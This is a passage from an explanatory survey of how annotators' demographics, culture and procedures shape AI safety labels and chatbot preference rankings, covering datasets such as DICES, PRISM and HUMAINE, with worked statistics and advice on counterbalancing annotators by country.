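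Annotators with the same traits also differed widely. In the model behind the table, an annotator who is one standard deviation stricter than others with the same traits has a ratio of 2.46. That difference is larger than the one between men and women, and nearly as large as that between South Asian and White annotators. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that combining traits barely improved the model's predictions.

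Later analyses of DICES suggest that demographic traits play a modest role. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement between annotators on DICES-350 (an alpha of only 0.24) and finds that their traits did little to predict their labels. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a similar project on AI-generated images, used annotators from 30 combinations of demographic traits and also found an overall agreement of 0.24, but low agreement alone is weak evidence of demographic differences.

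Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for polarisation, meaning that answers cluster around two opposing positions rather than scattering. They used only the DICES questions about unfair bias and found no polarisation in most conversations. In the rest, they compared each demographic group with random groups of the same size. Ethnicity mattered most, but on a scale from −1 to 1 every group's score was within 0.133 of zero. The score for African American annotators was positive in DICES-990 but negative in DICES-350. About 20 annotators per conversation were enough to measure polarisation fairly reliably, which is encouraging for researchers with small budgets.

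Groups can differ in how readily they say "unsafe" or in which conversations they object to. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) mentions an earlier analysis in which DICES groups differed mainly in how readily they said "unsafe", but gives no figures. If so, one group would flag the same conversations as another, plus some milder ones. Such a difference is close to a group effect, which largely cancels out of comparisons between chatbots. The lynching-tree conversation suggests that groups also differ in which conversations they object to.

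Narayanan points out that all the replies in DICES come from a single chatbot, so the dataset cannot show whether groups would disagree about which chatbot is safer (a system-by-group interaction).

### Nigeria, India and an older set of labels

In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) started from 1,095 short exchanges that already had safety labels, which they describe as reflecting Western culture. They asked three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to relabel the exchanges and give reasons. All six had a university degree, and four lived outside their country of birth.

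The share of exchanges labelled unsafe rose from 46 per cent in the original dataset to 88 per cent with the new labels. All six volunteers matched the original label on only 32.6 per cent of exchanges. The rise was largest for exchanges about biased opinions, from 44 to 99 per cent.

Part of the increase comes from how the researchers combined the votes. They counted an exchange as unsafe if at least three of the six volunteers said so, which meant that ties counted as "unsafe". If all six had voted by tossing a coin, about 66 per cent of exchanges would have been rated unsafe. But the three votes from each country could not tie, and both countries' majorities chose "unsafe" for 73 per cent of exchanges, far above the original 46 per cent.

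The original labels are also an imperfect record of Western opinion, because software assigned them for two of the five categories, about half the exchanges, and people checked only a sample. The gap remains in the other three categories, where the share marked unsafe rose from 49 to 95 per cent.

The difference is still hard to attribute to culture. Unlike the original annotators, the volunteers had individual training and had to justify each label. The volunteers often objected that the chatbot had failed to challenge a prejudiced user. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures approve of confronting bad behaviour while others prefer tact. But the volunteers' instructions defined agreement with a harmful message as unsafe, and a volunteer could reasonably have counted a failure to challenge the user as agreement.

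Volunteers from the same country did not reliably agree with each other. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 among the Indian volunteers, 0.19 among the Nigerians and 0.32 among all six. These figures imply that a Nigerian and an Indian typically agreed more than two Nigerians did. With only three volunteers per country, one person with unusual opinions could have produced this pattern.

Ajayi and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the exchanges. By one measure, its labels matched the original labels better than they matched the volunteers'. By another, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match), they were about as close to the Nigerian majority (0.42) as to the original labels (0.43). *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), a later study of several safety datasets, found that language models struggled to reproduce the ratings of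 people from different cultural groups, and warns against using the models to replace human raters.

### Why agreement is not validity

Suppose a chatbot's reply contains an insult that only one community would recognise. Outside that community, 5 per cent of people would call the reply unsafe, and inside it 80 per cent would. If a share p of a group says "unsafe", the chance that two of its members give the same label is

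p² + (1 − p)².

The chance that two outsiders agree is 0.05² + 0.95², or about 90 per cent. In a group with equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, 42.5 per cent would say "unsafe", and two random members would agree only 51 per cent of the time. A researcher who chose annotators for high agreement would choose the outsiders, who almost all miss the insult.

Annotators from outside a community can agree that a reply insulting it is "safe" because they share a blind spot. Correcting their agreement for chance helps little, because they could still agree very well about the other replies, and the insult would be one of many they confidently labelled "safe". The stricter group isn't always right either, since people can also share an exaggerated fear. To find out which group is right, researchers need evidence from outside the annotator groups, such as whether the reply hurt users in that community.

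Annotators can also develop a shared way of judging during a study. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) compares this to common law, where judges' rulings become precedents and each country's law develops separately. The researchers simulated six research groups, each made up of two of the paper's authors. All six groups rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting from the same one-sentence definitions.

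In two of the pairs, each person rated 50 replies alone, and then the pair discussed their differences for up to half an hour. If their average kappa was below 0.7, they rated the same replies again in a new order, and they moved on to new replies only once they passed. Both pairs reached 0.7, but agreement between people from different pairs was lower on all three qualities. The other four pairs always moved on to new replies after a discussion, and none reached 0.7.

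In the recorded discussions, the pairs used different but defensible rules. For information content, one pair rated how specific a reply was, while another considered its length and whether it was factually correct, so a chatbot that gives short, specific answers would do better with the first pair. For humanlikeness, some pairs looked only at the reply itself, so a word-for-word copy of something the user had just said could score highly. Others marked such a reply down because a person would be unlikely to repeat what the user had said.

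The pairs then wrote guidelines for online workers, whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with them in a trial. On humanlikeness, workers using one pair's guidelines had an average agreement of 0.56 with one another but only 0.22 with workers using another pair's. The guidelines made less difference to ratings of appropriateness. Across four of the pairs, average agreement was 0.42 among workers with the same guidelines and 0.38 among workers with different ones, perhaps because most people share an idea of what makes a reply appropriate.

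The pairs did not differ systematically in culture or demographic background, so the study did not test the effect of either. It shows that a few hours of discussion, like the Swedish annotators' four-hour session, can create a local standard.

Narayanan found an even sharper divergence between experts and crowdworkers in ratings of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, which researchers would normally consider good, but the correlation between the two panels' averages was 0.04.

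The two panels seem to have responded to different things. Differences between systems explained 30 per cent of the variation in the experts' coherence ratings but under 1 per cent in the crowdworkers', which is no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the news article being summarised. Their ratings were consistent but useless for choosing between systems. The experts also saw one another's scores before a second round of rating, so differences in procedure may explain some of the gap. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right.

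### Noise, carelessness or opinion

Poor work by annotators could explain much of the disagreement in these studies. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 annotators for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and the returning annotators in the earlier experiment often contradicted themselves.

The way DICES combines answers can also magnify mistakes. A single "yes" to any of the 16 safety questions makes the annotator's overall judgement "unsafe". If someone wrongly answers "yes" to 1 per cent of questions, about 15 per cent of safe conversations will be labelled unsafe. With the 24 questions of DICES-990, the figure would be about 21 per cent.

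Careless rating can look like a cultural difference. Suppose 10 per cent of conversations are unsafe and two groups hold identical opinions, but a fifth of the people in one group choose "safe" or "unsafe" at random. That group will label 18 per cent of conversations unsafe (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50) and appear more sensitive to harm. Random mistakes usually blur the differences between groups, but only if every group makes about equally many.

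To remove careless annotators, Homan and colleagues flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, then checked their answers by hand before excluding them. Without the manual check, this method could remove people whose experience makes them notice something the majority misses. Removing them would also raise agreement, making the remaining data look better.

Repeated ratings can separate some of these explanations. If many people judge the same conversation, one person's slip has little influence, and researchers can see whether opinion is truly divided. If the same person judges it twice, researchers can estimate how often people slip. Suppose annotators contradict themselves on 10 per cent of repeated items. If each answer has the same independent chance e of being a slip, then

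2e(1 − e) = 0.10,

which gives e ≈ 0.05. Two people with identical opinions would then also disagree about 10 per cent of the time. If different people actually disagree on 30 per cent of items, slips can't account for most of it.

But consistent answers are not necessarily thoughtful. An annotator who always clicks "safe" is consistent, and so is one who misunderstands a question the same way both times. An annotator who reads about a scandal between two phases may sincerely change their mind, but the calculation would count this as a mistake. Aroyo and colleagues accept that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from annotators' mistakes and badly designed questions.

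Asking annotators for their reasons can help explain why they disagree with a label. In one exchange from Ajayi and colleagues, a user asks who else is human but does not deserve the right to life, and the chatbot answers, "Pregnant women according to anti abortion advocates." The original label was "safe", but all six volunteers chose "unsafe". The researchers concluded that the volunteers had missed the sarcasm. But one of the Nigerian volunteers had recognised it and still chose "unsafe", writing that the bot's "sarcastic response can upset people".

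## Preferences and model rankings compared across groups

DICES includes only one chatbot, so it cannot show whether the choice of annotators changes which chatbot ranks highest. Testing that requires several chatbots, several groups, and enough votes from each group to tell a real preference from chance, and many studies have too few votes.

### Twenty-one models and 33 country studies

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and had most of them talk to some of 21 language models in late 2023. The models are now outdated, but how the researchers recruited people is still instructive.

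They used the platform Prolific, whose participants outside Britain and the United States are mostly in Europe and North America. To stop a few countries from dominating, they ran 33 separate country studies, each with its own quota, aiming for similar numbers of participants from each of the world's regions. They balanced men and women where they could. For Britain and the United States they recruited larger samples of about 300 people, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

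Even with quotas, researchers can recruit only people who are on the platform. The final group included 313 people from Europe, 118 from Africa and only 60 from Asia, and nearly two-thirds of participants were white.

Participants chose their own subjects. They had two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message in no more than 50 words. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100.

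The researchers then treated the ratings as contests, in which the higher-rated model won unless the scores were within five points of each other. They ranked the models using a long random walk. At each step, the walk picks a challenger to the current model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of their contests that the challenger won. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends there, which is higher for models that people prefer. Correcting for how generous each person was did not change the ranking, as one would expect if general generosity cancels out of comparisons.

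Some models ranked much higher or lower in particular regions than they did overall. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. But these are the largest movements among 21 models, so chance probably contributed to them.

When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole group, almost any of the top ten models could come out ahead by chance. In a sample of that size, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times. Two equally good models would split 14 comparisons 10–4 or more unevenly about 18 per cent of the time. The African group was hardly larger than 100 and the Asian group was smaller, so neither seven-place shift is good evidence of a regional preference.

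People in different regions also asked about different subjects, and the subject affected the ranking. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than participants elsewhere. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The researchers limited this effect by analysing people who had held equal numbers of each kind of conversation, but a model could still rank lower in a region because of the questions people there asked.

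### Choosing a chatbot for everyone

A change in ranking matters most when someone uses the ranking to choose a model. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group of participants choose one for everyone. They took the model with the group's highest average rating and measured how well it suited the whole population and particular parts of it. They repeated this many times with representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

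Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly. Groups made up only of American men chose worse models for the American population than representative groups of the same size did. People tended to be worse off when the group choosing the model excluded them.

Groups of 100 white Americans made choices that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those of representative groups of 100 Americans, but suited non-white people worse.

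This can happen because a homogeneous group with a strong preference reaches a decision more reliably. Suppose that 70 per cent of a population belongs to a majority that prefers chatbot A by 0.3 points, while the other 30 per cent prefers B by 0.2. The average preference is then

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.15

in favour of A. If individual preferences within each group have a standard deviation of 1, then 100 people from the majority will choose A 99.9 per cent of the time, and 100 representative people will choose it about 93 per cent of the time. The majority-only group more often picks the chatbot with the higher average, and the minority more often gets the one it likes less. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that leaving out the minority had improved the study.

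In the American sample, participants rated the most popular model highest in 45 per cent of the comparisons that included it. This is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance with four models, but participants still preferred another model's answer more than half the time.

### People in five countries, and the answers they can choose from

Annotators can express a preference only between answers that differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested whether language models' answers vary as much as people's preferences do.

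The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers in a local language. One answer was a language model's default, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values.

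Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts that researchers use to compare values around the world: secular, rational values versus traditional, religious ones, and self-expression versus survival, meaning economic and physical security. For example, a traditional answer to a user struggling with a loss might offer the comfort of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a balanced answer, and averaged each person's scores.

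In all five countries, the typical person was close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. A study with annotators from only one of these countries could therefore include a wide range of values, if it recruited as carefully as YouGov did.

The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

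The comparison probably exaggerates how much people vary. Each person saw about 14 requests on these two contrasts, or about seven on each if the researchers divided them evenly. Over seven requests, someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would have an expected average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some of the spread between people is due to chance. The models' averages are steadier because they answered every request. But chance does not explain why the models leaned to one side when people on average did not.

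This one-sidedness can hide disagreement between groups. When Zhang and colleagues took four answers from a model in the usual way, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets had no answer expressing traditional values, or none expressing survival values. An annotator who wanted such an answer could not vote for it. Two groups with very different values might then rank the chatbots in the same order because none offers what either group would like best.

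The researchers widened the choice by asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values. On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can compare annotators without the differences in subject that complicate PRISM.

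### Age, politics and ethnicity in Britain and America

HUMAINE has far more votes per group than PRISM, but from only two countries. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the project, with 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and 28 models. Each message participants typed went to both models they were comparing, and they voted after at least three exchanges.

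The researchers recruited similar numbers of participants for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. They fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the make-up of each country's population. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models.

The measure of disagreement is the average number of places, in either direction, between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank. This was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. It would be about nine places if a group's ranking were unrelated to the overall ranking, so the groups mostly agreed about which models were good.

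Some of these shifts are noise. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. But noise should affect age, politics and ethnicity to a similar degree, so it does not easily explain why the shift is twice as large for age as for ethnicity.

The top-ranked model also differed by age group. Mistral AI's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in that older group in both countries. Most students belong to the younger group, so a university that tested these models on its undergraduates might well have recommended one that older people liked much less.

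All three HUMAINE authors work for Prolific, which recruits people for research and therefore benefits if developers believe they need annotators from many demographic groups. PRISM is not fully independent evidence, because Kirk and colleagues also recruited through Prolific and thank Andrew Gordon, one of the three, for advice. Prolific's interest does not make the findings wrong, and Petrova and colleagues released their data so that others can check them, but it is a reason to want similar studies from researchers who do not sell access to participants.

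### What the 1 per cent describes

Prolific's June 2026 report on HUMAINE seems to weaken the case for recruiting annotators by demographic group. It covers 51 models and 50,769 votes that named a winner, and concludes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 per cent of how people judge.

The only 1 per cent figure in the detailed results concerns how much participants wrote in optional comments, which the company treats as a sign of engagement. It does not measure how well demographics explain which chatbot people choose. For styles of judgement, such as whether a person's choice rested on every quality or only some, the company reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, which is a very weak association on a scale from 0 to 1.

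Yet some models in the same report rank three to four places apart in the two countries. DeepSeek's models and the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen line rank higher in the United States, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT chat models rank higher in Britain. Prolific explains that demographics predict little about an individual's preferences, but that a slight preference in each person adds up over thousands of votes. This explanation is right, and a short calculation shows how slight the preference can be.

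### How 0.36 per cent can change the winner

Suppose two equally large groups vote on chatbots A and B. In group 1, 53 per cent of votes go to A, and in group 2, 47 per cent do. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Half of all votes go to A, so the total variance is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Each group's average is 0.03 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between the groups is

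0.03² = 0.0009.

Group membership therefore explains

0.0009 / 0.25 = 0.0036,

or 0.36 per cent of the variance in votes. Cramér's V for these votes is the square root of 0.0036, or 0.06, which is close to Prolific's figure for styles of judgement.

Knowing someone's group is almost useless for predicting their vote. Without it, a guess is right 50 per cent of the time, and with it, 53 per cent. But the two groups prefer different chatbots, and a large enough study will almost certainly find this:

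| Votes per group | Typical 95% interval for A's share in group 1 | Chance that both groups' results name the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63% | 48% |
| 500 | 49–57% | 82% |
| 2,500 | 51–55% | 99.7% |

The calculation assumes that every vote is independent. If the same people vote many times, a study needs more votes than calculated for the same certainty. With 100 votes per group, researchers would miss the disagreement or get at least one winner wrong more than half the time.

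With 2,500 votes each, two researchers who had recruited one group apiece would confidently report opposite winners.

Two groups can prefer different models without having opposite tastes. In group 2, 47% still prefer A, so giving everyone in that group A instead of B would disappoint 53 people in every hundred instead of 47. Whether that difference matters depends on the use. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, it might be reasonable to choose on price. With millions of users, however, six in every hundred would be a large number of people.

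A tilt of this size can also move a chatbot several places in a ranking when the chatbots are closely matched. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), from the company Springboards.ai, had 678 advertising and marketing professionals compare ideas from 16 models, such as concepts for a brand's next campaign. They converted 11,012 comparisons into Bradley–Terry strengths, which ranged from −0.27 to 0.18, so the best model would beat the worst only about 61 per cent of the time.

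If the 16 models were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 0.45 / 15 = 0.03 apart. Suppose one group gives a model 53 per cent of the votes against an opponent that is equally strong overall. In that group, the model's strength relative to its opponent is higher by

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12,

which is enough to move it four places. A shift of three or four places between countries may therefore reflect a difference of only a few votes in every hundred. Readers who want to know how much groups disagree should look at the win rates as well as the ranks.

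### Different leaderboards, different countries

Bhat and colleagues also found that the top-ranked model differed by country, with Americans preferring OpenAI's o3 and British and Australian participants preferring DeepSeek Chat. They describe these differences as modest and warn that subgroup rankings may be unstable.

Their results differ from HUMAINE's. They found no significant change in model rankings by age, the factor that made the most difference in HUMAINE. DeepSeek Chat did better in Britain than in the United States, whereas DeepSeek's models later did better among HUMAINE's American participants. Prolific connects its national split with an American preference for substance and a British one for style. Both results could be correct, because the studies used different versions of the models, and professionals judging campaign ideas may want something different from people chatting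 about health or sport. But the differences make it risky to generalise about national taste from a ranking on one task.

A leaderboard from a third country, France, raises similar difficulties. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where the French government lets visitors compare two anonymous models. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89 per cent of its data was in French. Two Mistral AI models ranked second and third out of 112 in the ranking of 16 June 2026, published in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*.

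The high rankings of Mistral's models are weak evidence that French annotators prefer French chatbots. The rankings are so uncertain that the second-placed model could really be ninth and the third-placed one fourteenth. Mistral's Magistral also did well among young people in Britain and the United States. Even if the high rankings are real, Mistral's models may write better French or suit the questions that visitors to the site ask. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and about a third of conversations concern science, technology or education.

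Termignon and colleagues warn that their ranking depends on the requests, the population of users and who decides to take part. All three differ between their ranking and HUMAINE's, as does the language. To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers would need French and British people to judge the same models' answers to the same requests, in a language both groups read well.

### How little traits predict

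Several studies outside HUMAINE also find that demographic traits are poor predictors of individual judgements. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets in which annotators labelled text, mostly social media posts, for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. Annotators' characteristics explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variance in the labels. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded annotators' attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics. By comparison, personal characteristics and attitudes explained about 72 per cent of the variance in how Americans said they had voted in the 2012 presidential election.

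These low percentages are less relevant to chatbot rankings than they seem. Hu and Collier's regression estimates a group effect, meaning whether people with a given trait give higher or lower ratings across all texts. If women preferred one half of the texts and men the other half by the same amount, gender would explain nothing in the regression. The regression would likewise miss a system-by-group interaction that changed which chatbot won.

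In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators across five tasks, including the DICES-350 safety labels. Each input combined a text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, so the model could in principle learn that a particular group objects to a particular kind of remark.

When the researchers tested the trained model on new annotators, demographic details barely improved its predictions over using the text alone. For annotators the model had already encountered, an identification number helped much more than demographics did. The improvement from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unusual enough to identify them. The model seems to have learned to recognise individuals rather than how groups judge.

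This is stronger evidence that traits reveal little about a person, but the safety data included only 104 annotators, so most combinations of traits had few examples. Country was not among the traits. A split of 53 to 47 per cent also improves predictions by only three percentage points, so this kind of test could easily miss a small preference that changes the winner.

People's past choices predict their preferences somewhat better than their demographics do. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) used PRISM data to predict which answers people would prefer. In one comparison, predictions based on a person's earlier conversations were about four percentage points more accurate than those based on demographics.

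Ratings in PRISM show how much people can differ over the same answer. In 40 cases, two or more people happened to send the same message and receive the same reply, and their highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 35 points out of 100. Eight people gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100. When one person rated identical replies in the same conversation, the scores differed by only about six points on average, so people were fairly consistent with themselves, at least within a conversation.

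### When the winner stays the same

In some comparisons, groups prefer the same chatbot but differ in how strongly they prefer it. *PLURAL* (2026), a project on adapting language models to different values, reports that participants preferred an adapted model to the unmodified version with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. The Brazilian result was not statistically significant, so the unmodified model might be just as popular there.

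A researcher who recruited only Indians would have picked the same model as one who recruited only Brazilians, but would have expected a much larger improvement. The study was also meant to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific had too few participants there.

Finch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that changing the annotators need not change the result. In 2024 they compared four groups judging conversations with the same four chatbots: 46 students who had held the conversations, eight students who only read them, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. For each pair of chatbots, they calculated the gap between the two in each group's judgments, using standard deviations for the 1-to-5 ratings. They then averaged how much these gaps differed between groups.

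On the rating scales, these differences rarely exceeded 0.2 unless one group was the developers. The groups agreed less in direct comparisons. Differences in how generously the groups rated cannot explain this, because they cancel out of both measures. Finch and colleagues recommend rating scales to researchers who want results that hold across groups.

The small samples make it hard to say exactly how stable the ratings were. With about 100 independent ratings per chatbot in each group, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.16 between groups with identical opinions. Most of the differences on the scales are therefore small enough to be noise, but the study could not have reliably detected a slight preference that would change the order of two similar chatbots.

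The developers were the exception, seeing larger gaps between chatbots than the other groups, especially in grammar, where their average gap was 1.10 standard deviations against 0.43 to 0.58 for the others. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict what ordinary users will think. This advice is sensible, but three developers are too few to represent the profession, and one or two unusual people could explain much of the difference.

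The four groups differed in expertise and in whether they had taken part in the conversations, but the researchers did not set out to vary culture or language. Every annotator was a native English speaker, and both groups of students came from the same university. The results suggest that researchers can often replace students with crowdworkers without changing the ratings much, but provide no evidence about replacing American annotators with Nigerian ones.

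## Balancing annotators by geography

Researchers need annotators from both Nigeria and the United States in one study to learn whether the two groups would choose the same chatbot. They also need to control which annotators judge which chatbot. If Americans supply most of one chatbot's ratings and Nigerians most of another's, a difference in how generously the two groups score can look like a difference between the chatbots. Geographic counterbalancing prevents this by keeping the proportion of annotators from each location the same for every chatbot.

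### What counterbalancing does

Experimenters counterbalance when a factor they are not studying could affect the results and they cannot remove it. The usual example is order. People who taste two soups may prefer the first because they are hungry, so an experimenter serves soup A first to half of them and soup B first to the rest. Hunger then raises both soups' scores equally. When annotators are balanced by geography, those in one country may still be harsher than those in another, but their harshness lowers every chatbot's average by the same amount.

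A study can recruit annotators from many countries without balancing the number from each. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 annotators compared suggested ways out of moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by three language models. The annotators came from ten countries, but 50 were from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada or Australia, and five countries had only one annotator each.

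Quotas control how many people join from each place, as in PRISM's separate country studies, but not which chatbots those people judge. A study could meet its quotas of 100 Kenyans and 100 Mexicans and still get most of chatbot A's ratings from the Kenyans.

Random assignment balances annotators' countries across chatbots well in large studies and less well in small ones. If researchers randomly split ten Kenyans and ten Mexicans between two chatbots, and annotators from one country score everything 0.5 points lower, the uneven mix will typically shift the difference between the chatbots by about 0.11 points. With 200 annotators, the typical shift is about 0.04. Researchers can eliminate this shift by randomising within each country, assigning half of its annotators to each chatbot.

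### Setting up the study

Consider a company that has users in Kenya, Mexico and the United Kingdom and wants to compare three chatbots. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose locations from the target population. The company needs annotators in these three countries, even if Canadians would be easier to find.
2. Recruit the same number of people in each location, say nine. If the company has more users in Mexico than in Kenya, it can reweight the results later.
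3. Have every location judge every chatbot's answers to the same requests. Ideally, each annotator judges all three chatbots, so that differences in individual generosity cancel too.
4. Rotate the order in which annotators see the chatbots, separately within each location.
5. Calculate the differences between chatbots for each location before combining them.

For the fourth step, researchers often use a Latin square, a grid in which each chatbot appears once in every row and once in every column:

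| Annotators in each location | Seen first | Seen second | Seen third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4, 5 and 6 | B | C | A |
| 7, 8 and 9 | C | A | B |

In every location, each chatbot comes first for three people, second for three and third for three. But A comes immediately before B in two of the three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB), and never immediately after it. If A's answers are so good that they make the next chatbot look poor, only B's ratings fall. Adding the three reversed orders (CBA, ACB and BAC) fixes this, although the number of annotators in each location must then be a multiple of six.

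Rotating the order of the chatbots across the whole study, but not within each location, can create a false disagreement between locations. Suppose annotators in Kenya and Mexico both prefer chatbot A to chatbot B by 0.2 points, but add 0.1 points to whichever they see first. If all the Kenyans see A first and all the Mexicans see B first, A will lead by 0.3 points in Kenya and by 0.1 in Mexico.

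Pairwise comparisons need counterbalancing too, even though a country's tendency to give high scores cannot affect which chatbot wins a vote. Suppose people in Kenya and Mexico like chatbots A and B equally, and either would beat chatbot C in 60 per cent of votes in Kenya and 50 per cent in Mexico. If A meets C only in Kenya and B meets C only in Mexico, the Bradley–Terry formula will rank A above B, although people in neither country prefer A to B.

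### How an uneven mix misleads

In the next example, annotators in country 2 score every chatbot 0.5 points lower than annotators in country 1, and both groups score A 0.2 points higher than B. The first two rows show each country's true averages, and the others show what a study would find with different mixes of annotators.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 3.70 | 3.50 | 0.20 |
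| Country 2 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% of A's ratings and 20% of B's from country 1 | 3.60 | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| 20% of A's ratings and 80% of B's from country 1 | 3.30 | 3.40 | −0.10 |
| 50% of both chatbots' ratings from country 1 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 0.20 |

With the first uneven mix, A's lead is two and a half times its true size. With the second, the worse chatbot wins. In general,

apparent difference = true difference + (A's share from country 1 − B's share from country 1) × gap between countries.

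For the first uneven mix, this is 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.5. A company could create such a mix by accident if it tested A mostly in Britain and then opened an Indian office before testing B.

The formula also shows that the mix of countries has to be the same for both chatbots, but the countries need not be equally represented. If country 1 supplied 80 per cent of the ratings for each chatbot, A would still lead by 0.2. However, equal numbers give the most precise comparison between the countries for a given number of annotators.

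### Opposite preferences

Counterbalancing separates the group effect from differences between the chatbots, but it does not remove a system-by-group interaction. In the earlier example, group 1 preferred A by 0.4 and group 2 preferred B by 0.1. If these groups are two countries with equal numbers of annotators, the combined result favours A by 0.15. The average is correct, but a developer who saw only that figure might launch A in a country where people prefer B.

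Reporting results by country can reveal the disagreement. For the next table, we assume that 50 annotators in each country all judge both chatbots, and that the differences they report have a standard deviation of 1. "Chance of detection" is how often the study would find a statistically significant result.

| | Preference for A | Typical 95% interval | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.68 | 81% |
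| Country 2 | −0.10 | −0.38 to 0.18 | 11% |
| Average of the two | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | 32% |
| Country 1 minus country 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 71% |

This study is more likely to show that the countries differ than which chatbot people prefer on average. A researcher who only pooled the ratings would usually report no clear winner and miss the differences between countries, which are the more interesting result.

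The disagreement here is easy to detect because it is large. For the same number of annotators, the standard error of the gap between two countries is twice the standard error of their average. Researchers would need about 390 annotators in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2.

### Nine annotators in each of ten countries

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) came close to the full design. The researchers tested whether Google's Gemini writes with more cultural awareness if it first looks up information, either in a specially built database or on the web. They wrote ten requests, such as one for a story about people eating fruit, and adapted them to ten countries: four in Asia (China, Indonesia, Iran and South Korea), three in Europe (Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom), two in North America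 (Mexico and the United States) and one in Africa (Ethiopia).

Nine annotators from each country read stories set in their own country. For every request, they saw one story from the unaided model and one from each look-up method, without knowing which was which, and rated each story from 0 to 4 for how culturally informed it was. Each method received 900 ratings, 90 from each country. The researchers randomised the order of the stories instead of using a Latin square. This probably made little difference, because within a country each method would come first about a third of the time, give or take five percentage points.

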